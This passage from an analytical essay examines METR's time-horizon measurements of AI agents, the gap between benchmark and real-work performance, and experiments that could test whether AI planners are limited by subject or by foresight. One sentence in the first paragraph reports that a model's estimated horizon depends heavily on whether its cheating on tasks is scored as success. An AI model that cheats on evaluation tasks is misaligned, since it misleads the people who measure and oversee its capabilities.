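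The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that different ways of treating human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The scoring of cheating can have an even larger effect, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR estimated at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). Equal ratios between horizons also don't mean equal progress. A statistical model of 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) implies that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

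Models' time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For September 1, benchmark scores suggested that the best models should succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. Naam calculates that this horizon was 133 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as the one on Google's (about 9 minutes).

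OpenAI's own figures don't fit well with the explanation that errors compound over long tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute and succeeded 80% of the time at 12 minutes, they would succeed only 3.5% of the time at three hours. Unless the two figures describe very different tasks, success falls with task length far more slowly than it would if errors compounded. The kind of task seems to matter more, since the same agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

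A long task doesn't require long foresight. An agent doing the equivalent of a week of programming can run the program every few minutes and fix what breaks. The growth in time horizons is therefore good evidence that AI can complete long tasks by using feedback, but weaker evidence that it can predict far ahead. It is weaker still as evidence that AI can take many subjects into account, because a week of programming may involve only one.

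The more open-ended tasks come closer to testing what a planner takes into account. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where almost any consideration might be relevant. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still decide what to work on and which results to pursue.

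These failures fit the idea that AI planners have a narrow sense of relevance, but they don't support computational hardness as the cause. People can't solve intractable problems either, yet they do better on the same tasks. A likelier cause is training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. This is close to what Barak and Edelman expected about long horizons, but better training methods might remove the obstacle.

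### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test for confinement by varying the number of interacting facts separately from the number of subjects they come from, since ordinary tasks mix the two. Some tasks would require combining four facts about trams, and others four facts from transport, football, crime and the metal trade that interact in the same way. Further tasks would use twelve facts instead of four. If planners did much worse when the same number of interacting facts came from more subjects, that would favor confinement by subject. If they did worse only when more facts interacted, their budget would be the better explanation. With a hundred tasks of each kind, researchers could reliably tell a success rate of 80% from one of 60%.

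The planner would have to find the facts itself, among everything it can look up, because a prompt that listed them would test only whether the planner can use them.

Testing the argument about time requires a different experiment, in which agents do the same long task with and without the chance to check their work along the way. If they succeed only when they can check it, Barak and Edelman are right that foresight fades quickly, and the week-long tasks show how much feedback can compensate. If agents still do well when they have to commit to the whole plan in advance, foresight reaches further than the pinball example suggests, at least for tasks of that kind.

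Naam reports that the gap between benchmarks and real work has been widening. If it keeps widening as models become more capable and get better access to information, that would support the view that the limit is lasting. If the gap shrinks once agents have the notes, colleagues and background that human researchers have, that would suggest the agents had been missing information, which is much easier to supply than a way around NP-hardness.
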